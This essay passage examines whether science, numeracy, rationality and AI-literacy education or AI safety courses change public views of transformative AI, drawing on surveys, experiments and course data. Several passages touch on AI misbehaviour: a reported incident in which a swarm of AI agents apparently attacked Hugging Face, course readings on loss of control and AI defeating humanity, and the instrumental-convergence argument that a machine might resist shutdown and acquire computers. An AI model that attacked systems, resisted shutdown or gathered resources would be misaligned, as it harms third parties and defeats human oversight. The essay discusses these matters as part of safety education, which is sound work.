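The figures for genetic medicine and nuclear power do not differ reliably from the 0.14 for science in general, but the figure for genetically modified food does. General science knowledge barely predicts attitudes to modified food, which resembles AI in being a specific product that people argue about. Knowledge of genetics predicts those attitudes slightly better. Allum and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters most when it is about the subject in question, although they were puzzled that the biology quiz also predicted attitudes to environmental science. If they are right, a school that wants to affect opinion about AI would do better with a course on AI than with more physics.

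A defender of science education could object that the quizzes measured knowledge poorly. They were short, many of the questions were easy, and Allum and colleagues accept that the scales are unreliable. Noise in a measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If, pessimistically, half the variation in both the quiz scores and the attitude scores was noise, the true correlation behind the 0.14 for science in general would be 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. That is no longer negligible, though other influences would still account for most of the variation.

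The direction of cause is harder to establish, because people who already like science read more about it and do better on the quiz. Allum and colleagues deliberately made no causal claim, and their figures cannot show that a new curriculum would shift attitudes by even 0.08.

### Liking science and believing a forecast

Even a strong correlation would have limited relevance here, because the pollsters asked whether modern science does more harm than good, or whether science and technology make life easier and more comfortable. Respondents who agree that life is more comfortable have not given a view on whether AI will match human intelligence by 2045. They may even be less concerned, since confidence that science turns out well is a reason to dismiss warnings about it. Someone who takes Good's intelligence explosion seriously could answer favourably, like Kurzweil, or unfavourably, like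 Yudkowsky since 2003.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge makes attitudes firmer and more coherent without pushing them in one direction. Allum and colleagues review an earlier British study which found that well-informed people gave more consistent answers across a set of questions, and that people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. Another British study found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it. This evidence suggests that a better-educated public would argue about AI more coherently and might disagree more.

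Two members of the same team, Sturgis and Allum (2004), made the more careful case for knowledge in *Science in society*. They pointed out that researchers who ran surveys tended to defend the deficit model, while those who did interviews and fieldwork stressed context and trust, so the two sides rarely tested their ideas on the same data. Sturgis and Allum tested hypotheses from both sides in one statistical analysis. They found that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes, contrary to critics who think it irrelevant. But it interacts with other influences, so the same knowledge can go with different attitudes in different people. The finding is therefore little help to a teacher trying to predict what attitudes her pupils will form.

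### When people who know more disagree more

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, spent years developing an explanation for why they might go in opposite directions. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people tend to form beliefs about a danger that fit the values of the groups they belong to. He sorts people on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and dislike interference with business, so they tend to doubt environmental dangers that would justify regulation. "Egalitarian communitarians" distrust commerce as a source of inequality and readily believe it does harm.

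Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested this idea against the deficit model. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, gave them a standard science quiz and tested their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with 14 word problems. If ignorance explained low concern, as the deficit model holds, concern should have risen with the scores, but it fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy.

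The decline is an average of two opposite trends. Concern rose with a combined score for science and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were most divided at the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same widening gap over nuclear power.

They think this is sensible behaviour for an individual. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. Their examples are an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming and an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Saying so would hurt both of them at work. Education makes them better at finding evidence for what their colleagues already believe.

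The correlations are about as small as those that Allum and colleagues found. Within each group, science and numeracy together account for less than 2% of the differences in concern, while the two groups' average ratings were far apart, at 3.15 and 7.4. The study is therefore strong evidence that science education would not have produced agreement about climate change, but weaker evidence that it made the disagreement worse. It was also a single survey of people who differed in many ways besides their scores. By 2012 Americans had been arguing about the climate for a long time, and the results might be different for an idea that few people have heard of.

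In 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that took advantage of this unfamiliarity, with about 1,850 adults. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatment for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, where higher scores were more favourable.

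The average was 2.66 without the two balanced paragraphs and 2.65 with them, but two groups with similar opinions each shifted 0.16 points, in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the paragraphs and 2.81 with them, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without them and 2.57 with them. A campaigner who checked only the average would have concluded that nobody had reacted.

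*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published version of the experiment, also reported no support for the idea that familiarity with nanotechnology leads people to approve of it. Among people who said they already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Supporters of the technology had taken this pattern in polls to mean that the public would come to favor it as people learned more. But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that. Kahan and colleagues found that education and individualist values, among other traits, predicted who had heard of nanotechnology. They estimated that a highly individualistic white man with a doctorate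 had a 63% chance of being familiar with it. The same caution applies to any poll in which people who know more about AI are either more or less worried than others.

The evidence for the split is weaker than its fame suggests. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, and the comparison divides them among four cultural types. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. A shift of 0.16 on a four-point scale is modest, although participants read only two short paragraphs. Those paragraphs gave facts about the technology itself, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a briefing than of what years of school science would do.

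### Attempts to replicate the numeracy effect

Kahan and other colleagues then tested the argument about numeracy in experiments. By 2017, their results on gun control suggested that Americans use their numerical skills less when the figures go against their politics, a tendency they called motivated numeracy. This would explain the climate pattern, because more numerate people have more skill to apply selectively.

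Later work has been mixed. The psychologists Ballarini and Sloman, while testing a way to reduce bias, reported failing to replicate the effect. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (*Key Insight*, 2017), questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested the effect on 746 Western Europeans, using figures about immigration. They found that people used their numeracy selectively, but not that the most numerate were more polarised than the rest.

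The second result matters more for schools. If everyone slightly misreads figures to suit their views, but numerate people do so no more than others, then teaching numeracy doesn't harm public debate, even if it doesn't settle it. Connor and colleagues also tested exercises meant to make participants reason more actively, so their study was not a simple repeat of Kahan's, and 746 people may be too few to reveal a small difference. Still, the claim that education worsens polarisation now looks doubtful outside the United States, while the claim that education alone doesn't bring people together has held up better.

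Views of AI may not follow the pattern at first. Kahan's mechanism requires an issue on which a person's friends already agree, and that agreement takes time to form. In 2009, believing in the singularity did not mark anyone as left or right. However, the nanotechnology experiment suggests that people can take sides quickly, without guidance from politicians, if a technology reminds them of older disputes over business and regulation.

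### Teaching people to see a doubling curve

Perhaps general knowledge is too broad, and one well-chosen skill would do more. The obvious candidate is understanding exponential growth, because so many forecasts about AI depend on it. Someone who sees the series 3, 6, 12, 24 and keeps adding the last step of 12 will expect 144 after ten more steps, but doubling gives 24,576. Exponential growth bias is usually milder than this.

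People who know of the bias still show it, so a warning is not enough. They need a procedure they will use, such as counting the doublings and multiplying, and they need to notice when a problem calls for it. Kurzweil's genome example provides the procedure, but it is unclear whether it helps people notice when to use it.

Training can at least change how people judge risks. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) trained people in approximate arithmetic, which means estimating sums instead of working them out exactly. The trained participants then made more consistent risk judgements. This study fills a gap in the climate survey that Ellen Peters had worked on with Kahan, because researchers who raise numeracy themselves know that the change in numeracy came before the change in judgement. But consistent judgements can still be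 mistaken, and estimating sums is a different task from judging whether a trend in computing will continue.

Psychologists call it transfer when people apply a skill to a subject other than the one they learned it on. Nobody seems to have published a trial that teaches exponential growth with savings accounts or epidemics and then measures what the students think about AI. Such a trial would not be difficult to run. One class would learn to count doublings while another spent the same hours on something else. A month later, a different researcher would ask both classes to estimate a growing quantity from computing, without reminding them of the lesson. The test should include at least one trend that is about to flatten. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a new tendency to overestimate growth for understanding.

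The flattening trend matters because early growth looks much the same whether or not it will soon stop. An epidemic doubles every few days until it runs short of people to infect. A student can't use arithmetic alone to work out when that will happen or what the doubling time is. A system whose capability doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one whose capability doubles every six months grows about a millionfold. Two students who have mastered the lesson equally well can therefore make ten-year forecasts that differ by a factor of a thousand because they read different estimates of the doubling time, and choosing between those estimates requires knowledge of AI.

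### Rationality training

While his institute was building communities instead of campaigning, Yudkowsky proposed a broader approach. He wanted to improve how people reason about everything, hoping that particular errors would disappear as a result. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky (2009) used religion as his test case because he regarded it as an error. He asked what a teacher could teach that is true and generally useful and would also cause students to lose their faith, without mentioning religion. His list included the rules of evidence and probability, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), the pressure to conform, and how to actually change one's mind. He thought most of it would fit into a first-year university course.

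Yudkowsky described the method more exactly than most advocates of general education have, and he also described a trial of it. Researchers would survey the students five years later and compare them with a control group. Any hint about religion during the course would spoil the experiment. The same design could be used to study complacency about AI instead of religion. But it was a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky gave no results.

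Yudkowsky's own examples count against the idea that more science education would be enough. He named two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, as brilliant scientists who had kept their religion. A believer would say that they had reached a different conclusion. But if faith is a failure of reasoning, as Yudkowsky believes, then decades of outstanding scientific work did not teach them to reason well about a question outside their field, and no school will teach its pupils that much science. His answer was that scientists learn good laboratory habits without learning why they work, so an explicit course in reasoning could succeed where a scientific career had not. That is possible, but the evidence so far resembles what the institute offered in 2013, its own impression of the readers Yudkowsky's essays had attracted, and people who finish a long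 series of essays on probability were probably unusual to begin with.

A researcher who ran Yudkowsky's trial on AI would also have to decide what counts as success. Yudkowsky was sure of the right answer about religion, so he could count the students who reached it. People don't agree on the right answer about the singularity. Kurzweil could say the course had failed if the trained group became more worried than the control group, and MIRI could say the same if it became calmer. The researcher would do better to test whether students can state the strongest objection to their own view, or to score their forecasts of events over the next year.

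It is unclear whether learning to reason well would make students more or less alarmed about AI. In his talk "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Yudkowsky emphasized the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more plausible when it has more detail, although each added detail makes it less probable (The New Atlantis, 2009). Vivid stories of AI disaster are therefore less probable than they seem. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole has a chance of $0.8^5$, or about 33%. But the same reasoning applies to a detailed story about how engineers will spot the danger in time and fix it, and there may be many other routes to disaster. A student who understands the fallacy will distrust both kinds of story.

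The reporter thought the example was ridiculous because something can be plausible without being probable. He heard the lesson from its best-known advocate and immediately rejected it.

Some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have wanted to extend such training to everyone by making ethics, statistics, psychology and some economics core subjects in secondary schools. They reason that politicians follow voters, so voters must be able to weigh distant dangers against present costs. They admit that the effect on rationality is speculative. Kahan's refinery worker raises a further difficulty. If people reason badly about public questions because a single vote changes nothing while dissenting from their group loses them friends, then they already have the ability to reason well but lack the incentive, which a statistics course doesn't change.

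### How long a new curriculum takes

Suppose all these doubts are misplaced and the lessons work. They still reach the population one school year at a time. Count adults as everyone from 18 to 79 and assume that each year of age has the same number of people. There are then 62 year groups, and each class that leaves school makes up 1/62 of adults, or 1.6%. If every pupil takes the new course in the final year of school, then after ten years

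$$\frac{10}{62} \approx 16\%$$

of adults have had it. If it raises their estimate of the likelihood of transformative AI by 10 points, and the whole effect lasts, the average among all adults goes up by $0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$ points.

Those assumptions are generous. At Harvard, Soares argued directly for his conclusion to people who had chosen to come, and the average moved by about 6 points, so a 10-point shift from a course that never mentions AI would be remarkable. If half the effect fades, the gain after ten years is 0.8 points. The gain is also about 0.8 points if pupils take the course at 12, because only five of the year groups taught in that decade will have turned 18 by its end. Governments would also need time to agree on the syllabus and train the teachers.

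How much the delay matters depends on when one expects the singularity. A final-year course that began in 2026 would have reached 6% of adults by 2030, the latest date that Vinge thought likely, and moved the average by 0.6 points. By 2045, Kurzweil's date, it would have reached 31% and moved the average by about 3 points. It would reach half of all adults in 2057. This pace may be fast enough for someone who expects the singularity late in the century or never, since each new class gets the lessons without another campaign. But anyone who expects it within ten years has to reach people who have already left school, because the oldest people to have taken the course would be only 27 by then.

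## Teaching how present AI works

People need some knowledge of AI to choose between forecasts of its progress, and AI literacy programmes teach it. Because these programmes also reach adults at work, they can spread that knowledge through the population faster than a new school course would. But they cover only existing systems, and their designers mostly had employers, pupils and regulators in mind, and seldom people trying to decide whether a singularity is likely.

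### What the programmes teach and leave out

The European Union is the only jurisdiction with a binding, economy-wide duty to support AI literacy, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a think-tank brief. From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf. A bank must therefore support AI literacy for the employee who runs its credit-scoring system, but Article 4 does not require it to do so for the customers whose credit it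 scores.

The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A lesson on future AI could fit this definition, but the wording doesn't call for one. The act's opening chapter, which contains both the definition and the duty, mentions neither superintelligence nor loss of control. It defines "systemic risk" as a society-wide risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, but doesn't require employers to teach it.

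Interface proposes three levels of workplace training. Everyone would learn what AI is, which systems their organisation uses, and that these systems can make up answers, show bias or expose private data. Regular users would also learn to write prompts and check the output. People who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would learn to notice malfunctions and override the system. Only this last level covers control at any length, and it depends on people being able to intervene when they spot a fault, whereas warnings about superintelligence concern machines that people could not override.

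The European Commission and the OECD presented a separate framework for schools on 18 June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes the aim as preparing young people to engage with AI "confidently and responsibly". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners* lists the framework's four domains: engage with AI, create with AI, manage AI and shape AI. All four titles describe what pupils do with the technology, though a teacher could use "shape AI" to ask where it is heading.

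The best-known AI course for the general public is Finland's Elements of AI, a free online introduction to basic concepts that began in 2018. Its organisers hoped to reach 1% of EU citizens, and Interface counts more than two million enrolments worldwide. Even if all two million students lived in the EU, they would make up less than 0.5% of its roughly 450 million residents. If they all finished the course and permanently raised their estimate of the likelihood of transformative AI by 10 percentage points, the EU average would rise by about 0.04 points.

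Governments can reach far more people by making lessons compulsory. After China's education ministry told schools to teach AI, Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils, nearly as many as Elements of AI has attracted in eight years. Britain wants to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with Google, Microsoft and IBM. Interface notes that governments outside the EU have mostly focused on preparing people to adopt AI, and that corporate training often puts productivity ahead of understanding how systems fail.

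Nobody yet knows how much these programmes teach. Interface reports in the full version of its brief that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. The available tests were made for students and the general population, and researchers have checked few of them for anything beyond basic validity.

### What a learner might conclude

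A teacher could explain how engineers train a language model. The engineers start with a very large set of random numbers, called parameters, which the model uses to predict the next word of a text. Software then compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model writes fluently, although nobody has given it rules for doing so.

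Students who learn how present AI works may leave less worried. One had assumed that a program must have a sense of humour to tell which jokes are funny. AI may seem less magical to her now that she knows a program can do this from patterns in what people have laughed at. Another, whose idea of AI came from *The Matrix*, had assumed that a chatbot that says it is lonely must have a mind. He now has less reason to believe the chatbot, because he knows it learned from the writing of lonely people.

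A third student had assumed that engineers write down what the machine may do, as they would for a lift. She learns that if the behaviour comes from training, engineers cannot find the faulty line and correct it. They have to test the model, train it further and test it again, and they may miss a situation they never tried. She could understand the lesson equally well and reasonably leave more worried. A survey of the class might show no change in average concern, as in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, where two groups moved in opposite directions.

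Many pupils are never taught how AI works. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) cites a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, pupils pressed a button or ran a finished model without seeing how it worked. A separate review of 133 activities found that only about 3% covered both how an algorithm works and how it affects society. A pupil who trains an image classifier by clicking on a web page may still find it mysterious.

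### People who know less want to use it more

Most people expect knowledge of AI to make someone keener to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups about this, and 64% to 74% of each group expected it. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

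In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that lower AI literacy went with greater receptivity to AI. The pattern appeared across 27 countries. Undergraduates who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another sample, people with lower scores had used AI more over the previous six months. They suggest that people who don't know how a machine could write a poem without feelings are more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe when it writes one, which makes them want to use it.

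The last study by Tully and colleagues supports this explanation. They randomly assigned participants to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities or tasks that do not. People with low literacy were more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, while people with high literacy were more receptive for the second. But all seven studies measured literacy and none taught it, so they can't show that a course would make its students less keen on AI. People who already dislike relying on machines may read more about them.

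People with higher AI literacy thought AI more capable and more ethical, and were less afraid of its effect on humanity. Their lower fear therefore doesn't seem to come from finding AI unimpressive. People with lower literacy were keener to use AI but also more afraid of it, so pollsters who take enthusiasm for chatbots as a sign of unconcern would misread them.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies design and market AI for people with low AI literacy, and warn that demystifying it may reduce its appeal. A discussion question in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the risk that customers may overestimate what AI can do. Teachers who correct this overestimate may therefore be working against companies' advertising.

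Other researchers have linked knowledge with more concern. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. The two findings are compatible because someone can think a chatbot will often mislead its users without fearing for humanity.

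### Naming a risk and noticing one

A student may worry about "bias" on a questionnaire and then overlook it in a product. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, looked for this gap by surveying 139 students, most of them at one American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read descriptions of ten uses of AI that didn't name any risk, and said how risky each use seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

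Students specialising in computer science or data science were more concerned about the named risks than the 23 students from other fields. They were not reliably more or less concerned about the ten uses, but were more willing to adopt them. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity may lead to overconfidence.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Computer science | Data science | Other fields |
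|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, named | 4.08 | 3.99 | 2.74 |
| Drones that respond to threats | 3.54 | 3.32 | 3.61 |
| Misuse, named | 4.33 | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Public surveillance system | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.74 |
| Privacy, named | 4.25 | 3.97 | 3.43 |
| Smart-home assistant | 3.13 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| All ten uses | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.11 |

The figures do not show that specialists missed the risks. They saw less danger than the others in surveillance but more in the smart-home assistant, and over all ten uses the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The individual rows are also uncertain because the comparison group had only 23 people. Nor is there a correct rating, since a student can think privacy is a serious problem in general and a smart speaker a minor case of it. And because people choose their degrees, enthusiasm for AI may have led the specialists to study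 computer science.

The survey also suggests that the wording of questions affects the ratings. Across all students, named risks averaged 3.70 and described uses about 3. The vaguest item, "general AI risks", got the lowest rating, 2.99. A course that teaches a list of risks could raise scores on a questionnaire that repeats the list without changing how its students use AI. None of the 12 items mentioned superintelligence or loss of control.

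Younger students also worry mainly about problems they can see. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (Heilala, Sikström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 163 pupils at a Finnish upper secondary school ticked their concerns about using AI in schoolwork from a list of 14. The pupils most often ticked inaccuracy, bias, cheating, and becoming less critical, less creative or less knowledgeable. Those who rated their own AI skills lower ticked more items and connected worries about their own creativity and critical thinking. Those who rated their skills higher tended to connect bias, inaccuracy and cheating.

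The title implies that competence shapes concern, which a single survey cannot show. Heilala and colleagues also measured confidence rather than knowledge. The median self-rating was 17 out of 20, so some pupils in the "low-competence" group thought they were quite good. The list of concerns covered only schoolwork, so pupils could not use it to report worry about superintelligence.

Li and colleagues used less restrictive questions. They randomly assigned 960 Americans to scenarios about a fictional chatbot, each based on a type of failure that had really occurred. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as careless data collection by developers. People can evidently use a chatbot well without knowing much about how it was built. This matters for public awareness of the singularity because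 arguments about losing control of AI mostly concern development, which users cannot see.

Few studies have examined whether any of this knowledge affects views of superintelligence. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, almost absent from the empirical studies.

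### Trust that fits the machine

If literacy makes some people trust AI more and others trust it less, teachers need a better goal than raising or lowering trust. Haritz and colleagues propose calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as far as its abilities justify. They contrast this with overtrust, where people rely on a system more than it deserves, and undertrust, where they rely on it less than it deserves.

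A poll can miss an improvement in calibration. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 95% of common questions correctly but only 45% of obscure ones. Before a course, a student trusts it 70% of the time on both. Afterwards, she trusts it 95% of the time on common questions and 45% on obscure ones. If she asks equal numbers of each, her average is still 70%. A pollster who asks how much she trusts AI will conclude that the course did nothing, although the student now knows when to check the answer.

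Haritz and colleagues propose having pupils explain a model before they train one. In their example, a class sorts cards of animals by features such as size, draws the sorting rules as a branching diagram and then writes them as a program. Pupils first use a ready-made version, then alter it and finally build their own. Haritz and colleagues base the proposal on other researchers' work on teaching and trust, and they do not report a trial of whether pupils taught this way trust AI more accurately.

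The choice of example could also mislead pupils. They can read every rule in the animal diagram and see which one sorted a bat with the birds, but nobody can read a large language model that way. A class that studies only the diagram may stop seeing AI as magic and wrongly conclude that engineers understand every AI system in the same detail.

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to take an AI course or not. Free online courses would make this easy, since organisers could have a random half of applicants start three months later and survey everyone before that half began. The survey would need separate questions about knowledge, trust in today's systems, fear and the likelihood of transformative AI.

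### A foundation for judging forecasts

Supporters can argue that AI literacy is the most honest preparation for hearing predictions about AI, because the teacher need not have a conclusion in mind. It equips students to reject bad arguments on both sides, such as that a chatbot's plea for freedom proves it wants to escape, or that a machine can only do what its programmers told it. When a company announces that its model beats experts on a test, students can ask whether the test questions were in the training data. People who lack this knowledge have to rely on how confident a speaker sounds, which doesn't help them when confident speakers disagree.

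This is a good reason to teach AI literacy first, but AI literacy isn't enough. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether research gets harder faster than machines speed it up, and a student may know exactly how engineers train a model but have no idea whether it does. To understand that question, she needs lessons about the argument itself.

The usual objection is that lessons about today's systems go out of date. People who took Elements of AI in its first year did so about four years before ChatGPT appeared. The school framework has developed slowly compared with the technology. A draft came out in May 2025 (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*), and the final version followed thirteen months later. The international PISA survey will first assess pupils' media and AI literacy in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and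 the European Commission* (2026). Workplace training has a similar weakness. Interface recommends at least annual reviews for people who oversee high-risk systems, but sets no such interval for the basic training that everyone else gets.

Out-of-date lessons may do more harm than no lessons. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first figure one heard. A pupil who learned in 2022 to recognise AI pictures by the extra fingers may have remembered that AI can't draw hands, and kept underestimating AI after the hands improved. The Finnish pupils often ticked inaccuracy as a complaint, and that impression could become a similar anchor. This is plausible, but none of the studies here followed learners long enough to test it.

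As a partial answer, Li and colleagues propose teaching types of failure instead of lists of current faults. They draw on education research suggesting that people who understand a mechanism can reason better about new cases. Engineers still train behaviour into a model instead of writing it, as they did several generations of chatbots ago, whereas the extra fingers in AI-generated images did not last. But Li and colleagues measured what people already knew and did not test whether teaching a type of failure helps anyone recognise it in a later system.

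A teacher could also reuse old lessons by giving the same ten tasks to a current model every year and keeping the answers. Each new class could then compare the latest model's mistakes with earlier ones and see which limits have disappeared and which remain.

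## Teaching transformative AI directly

Pupils who compare each year's model with the last can see that AI is improving, but they have to study the arguments for and against expecting transformative AI to judge whether AI might speed up its own improvement and to understand why a more capable machine could be dangerous as well as useful. So far, nonprofits, student groups and a few universities do most of this teaching, and many of the teachers hope their students will go on to work on reducing the danger.

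### Where people can study it

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started in Britain in 2022, probably runs the best-known courses, which are free and online. Students read for two or three hours, then discuss the material on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. In *Who we are*, BlueDot Impact's staff estimated that over 100 local groups were also teaching from its curricula. Other groups write their own curricula. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no homework. It covers neural networks, then forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), then how a model can acquire goals that its makers did not intend.

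Teachers can also use a textbook, such as *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, offers its own teaching materials and reports that more than 550 students a year take the specialised training programmes that use them. At Harvard, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a seminar on AI safety and alignment to 65 students in autumn 2025. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to.

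Someone with less time can take BlueDot Impact's two-hour *Future of AI* course or a one-hour Coursera module from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The module covers how machines with human-level or greater intelligence would alter global power and defence. One person who has studied superintelligence may therefore have learned to worry about losing control of a machine, while another may have learned to worry about falling behind a rival country.

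Visitors to AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site started by the British video-maker Rob Miles, can look up their own objection and read a short reply with links to longer ones. This works well for a reader with one doubt, but she may never come across questions she hasn't thought of.

The earlier commercial model was Singularity University, an unaccredited school that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in California in 2008. In its early years it charged $25,000 for a ten-week summer programme and sold much shorter courses to executives. Students learned about "exponential technologies" and planned companies that might use them to help a billion people. They heard Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which accelerating technology is mainly an opportunity. A school that sells this view to executives has little commercial reason to dwell on what could stop the acceleration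 or whether people would survive it.

### A syllabus, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact recommends that newcomers begin with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course they can take in five days or over five weeks. In September 2026, the course had five units.

**The Race to AGI.** Students describe the future they want, then study why companies and countries might race even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race, but each fears being the only one to slow down. Without a way to check on each other, both race. Students then discuss how to respond to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) found that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had probably carried out the attack.

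The **Drivers of AI Progress** unit covers what makes AI improve, what it can do and how progress could speed up, including Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. An earlier edition of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* set aside about an hour for this idea. Its required readings included "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence", a popular essay that presents such an explosion as likely and near.

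**Pathways to Harm.** Students study loss of control, authoritarian rule and the use of AI to make biological weapons, and then combine the arguments. In an earlier edition of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, they read the essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and another on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

**Strategies for the AGI Transition** includes the technical problem of making AI safe and proposals for controlling the pace of development. "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation" come near the end. Earlier students instead studied three layers of defence: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous systems and withstanding whatever got past both. If the layers are independent and each stops 80% of disasters, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, get through. But the layers may not be independent, because a machine clever enough to get past one may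 get past the others for the same reason. A good discussion group would spend its time on the assumption of independence.

**Start Contributing.** Students choose a focus, study one area in more depth and make a plan. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* describes a version in which they filled in a personal action plan.

Together the units cover most of what a person would need to know to explain why others worry. A fifth of the course is about what the student will do about it.

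### Who enrols and who finishes

BlueDot Impact's course page says AGI Strategy is for professionals who want to redirect their skills, people heading for jobs in AI safety, and newcomers who are serious about having a large impact. All of them have to apply. Public awareness campaigns aim at a different and much larger audience. BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, which would be about one in 5,500 British adults if they all lived in Britain.

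More participants finish than one might expect of a free online course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) covers a longer BlueDot course that ran for about four months. Attendance was still 67% in the eighth session, and half the participants completed a project, up from 17% in early 2023. BlueDot judged 56% of the projects to be high-quality, so 28% of participants completed a project that met that standard.

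LinkedIn advertising cost BlueDot £228 for each student it accepted, and the other platforms it tested cost more. At that price, filling a million places would take £228 million in advertising, even if students did not become harder to find as numbers grew.

The organisers of a 2022 alignment course later followed up on the 342 people they had accepted. They found that 18 had been working on AI safety before the course and 123 were doing so about two years later. Of the 105 who had entered the field, 85 had already said that they wanted to. The organisers credited the course with most of the other 20, judging from earlier career plans and a survey of alumni. If all 20 would otherwise have done something else, the course recruited about one student in 17. At £440 per student, each recruit cost about £7,500. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2000 that it would take a thousand readers to produce one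 helper, but people who apply for a course are evidently more likely to help than people who read a magazine.

Nobody knows how many of the 20 would have entered the field anyway. The organisers rejected about 100 applicants, whose careers would have provided an imperfect but useful comparison.

Evidence about what students understood is more limited. Jones says most of the participants he and his colleagues interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Participants marked their own answers to the comprehension questions.

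### Why an explanation might work

Supporters of direct instruction think people most need to learn how the singularity would come about, which general science lessons don't explain. Without an explanation of how a machine could escape human control, people have to judge the claim by who makes it and how strange it sounds.

A common objection to the warnings is that people could always switch off a misbehaving machine. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that most goals would give a machine reasons to prevent a shutdown and acquire more computers. For example, a machine with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible can prove more if it keeps running and has extra computers, so it has a reason to pursue both even if nobody asked it to. A sceptic can answer that this assumes a machine that pursues one goal without limit, and that training may not produce such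 machines. Teaching both sides at least helps students understand what the dispute is about.

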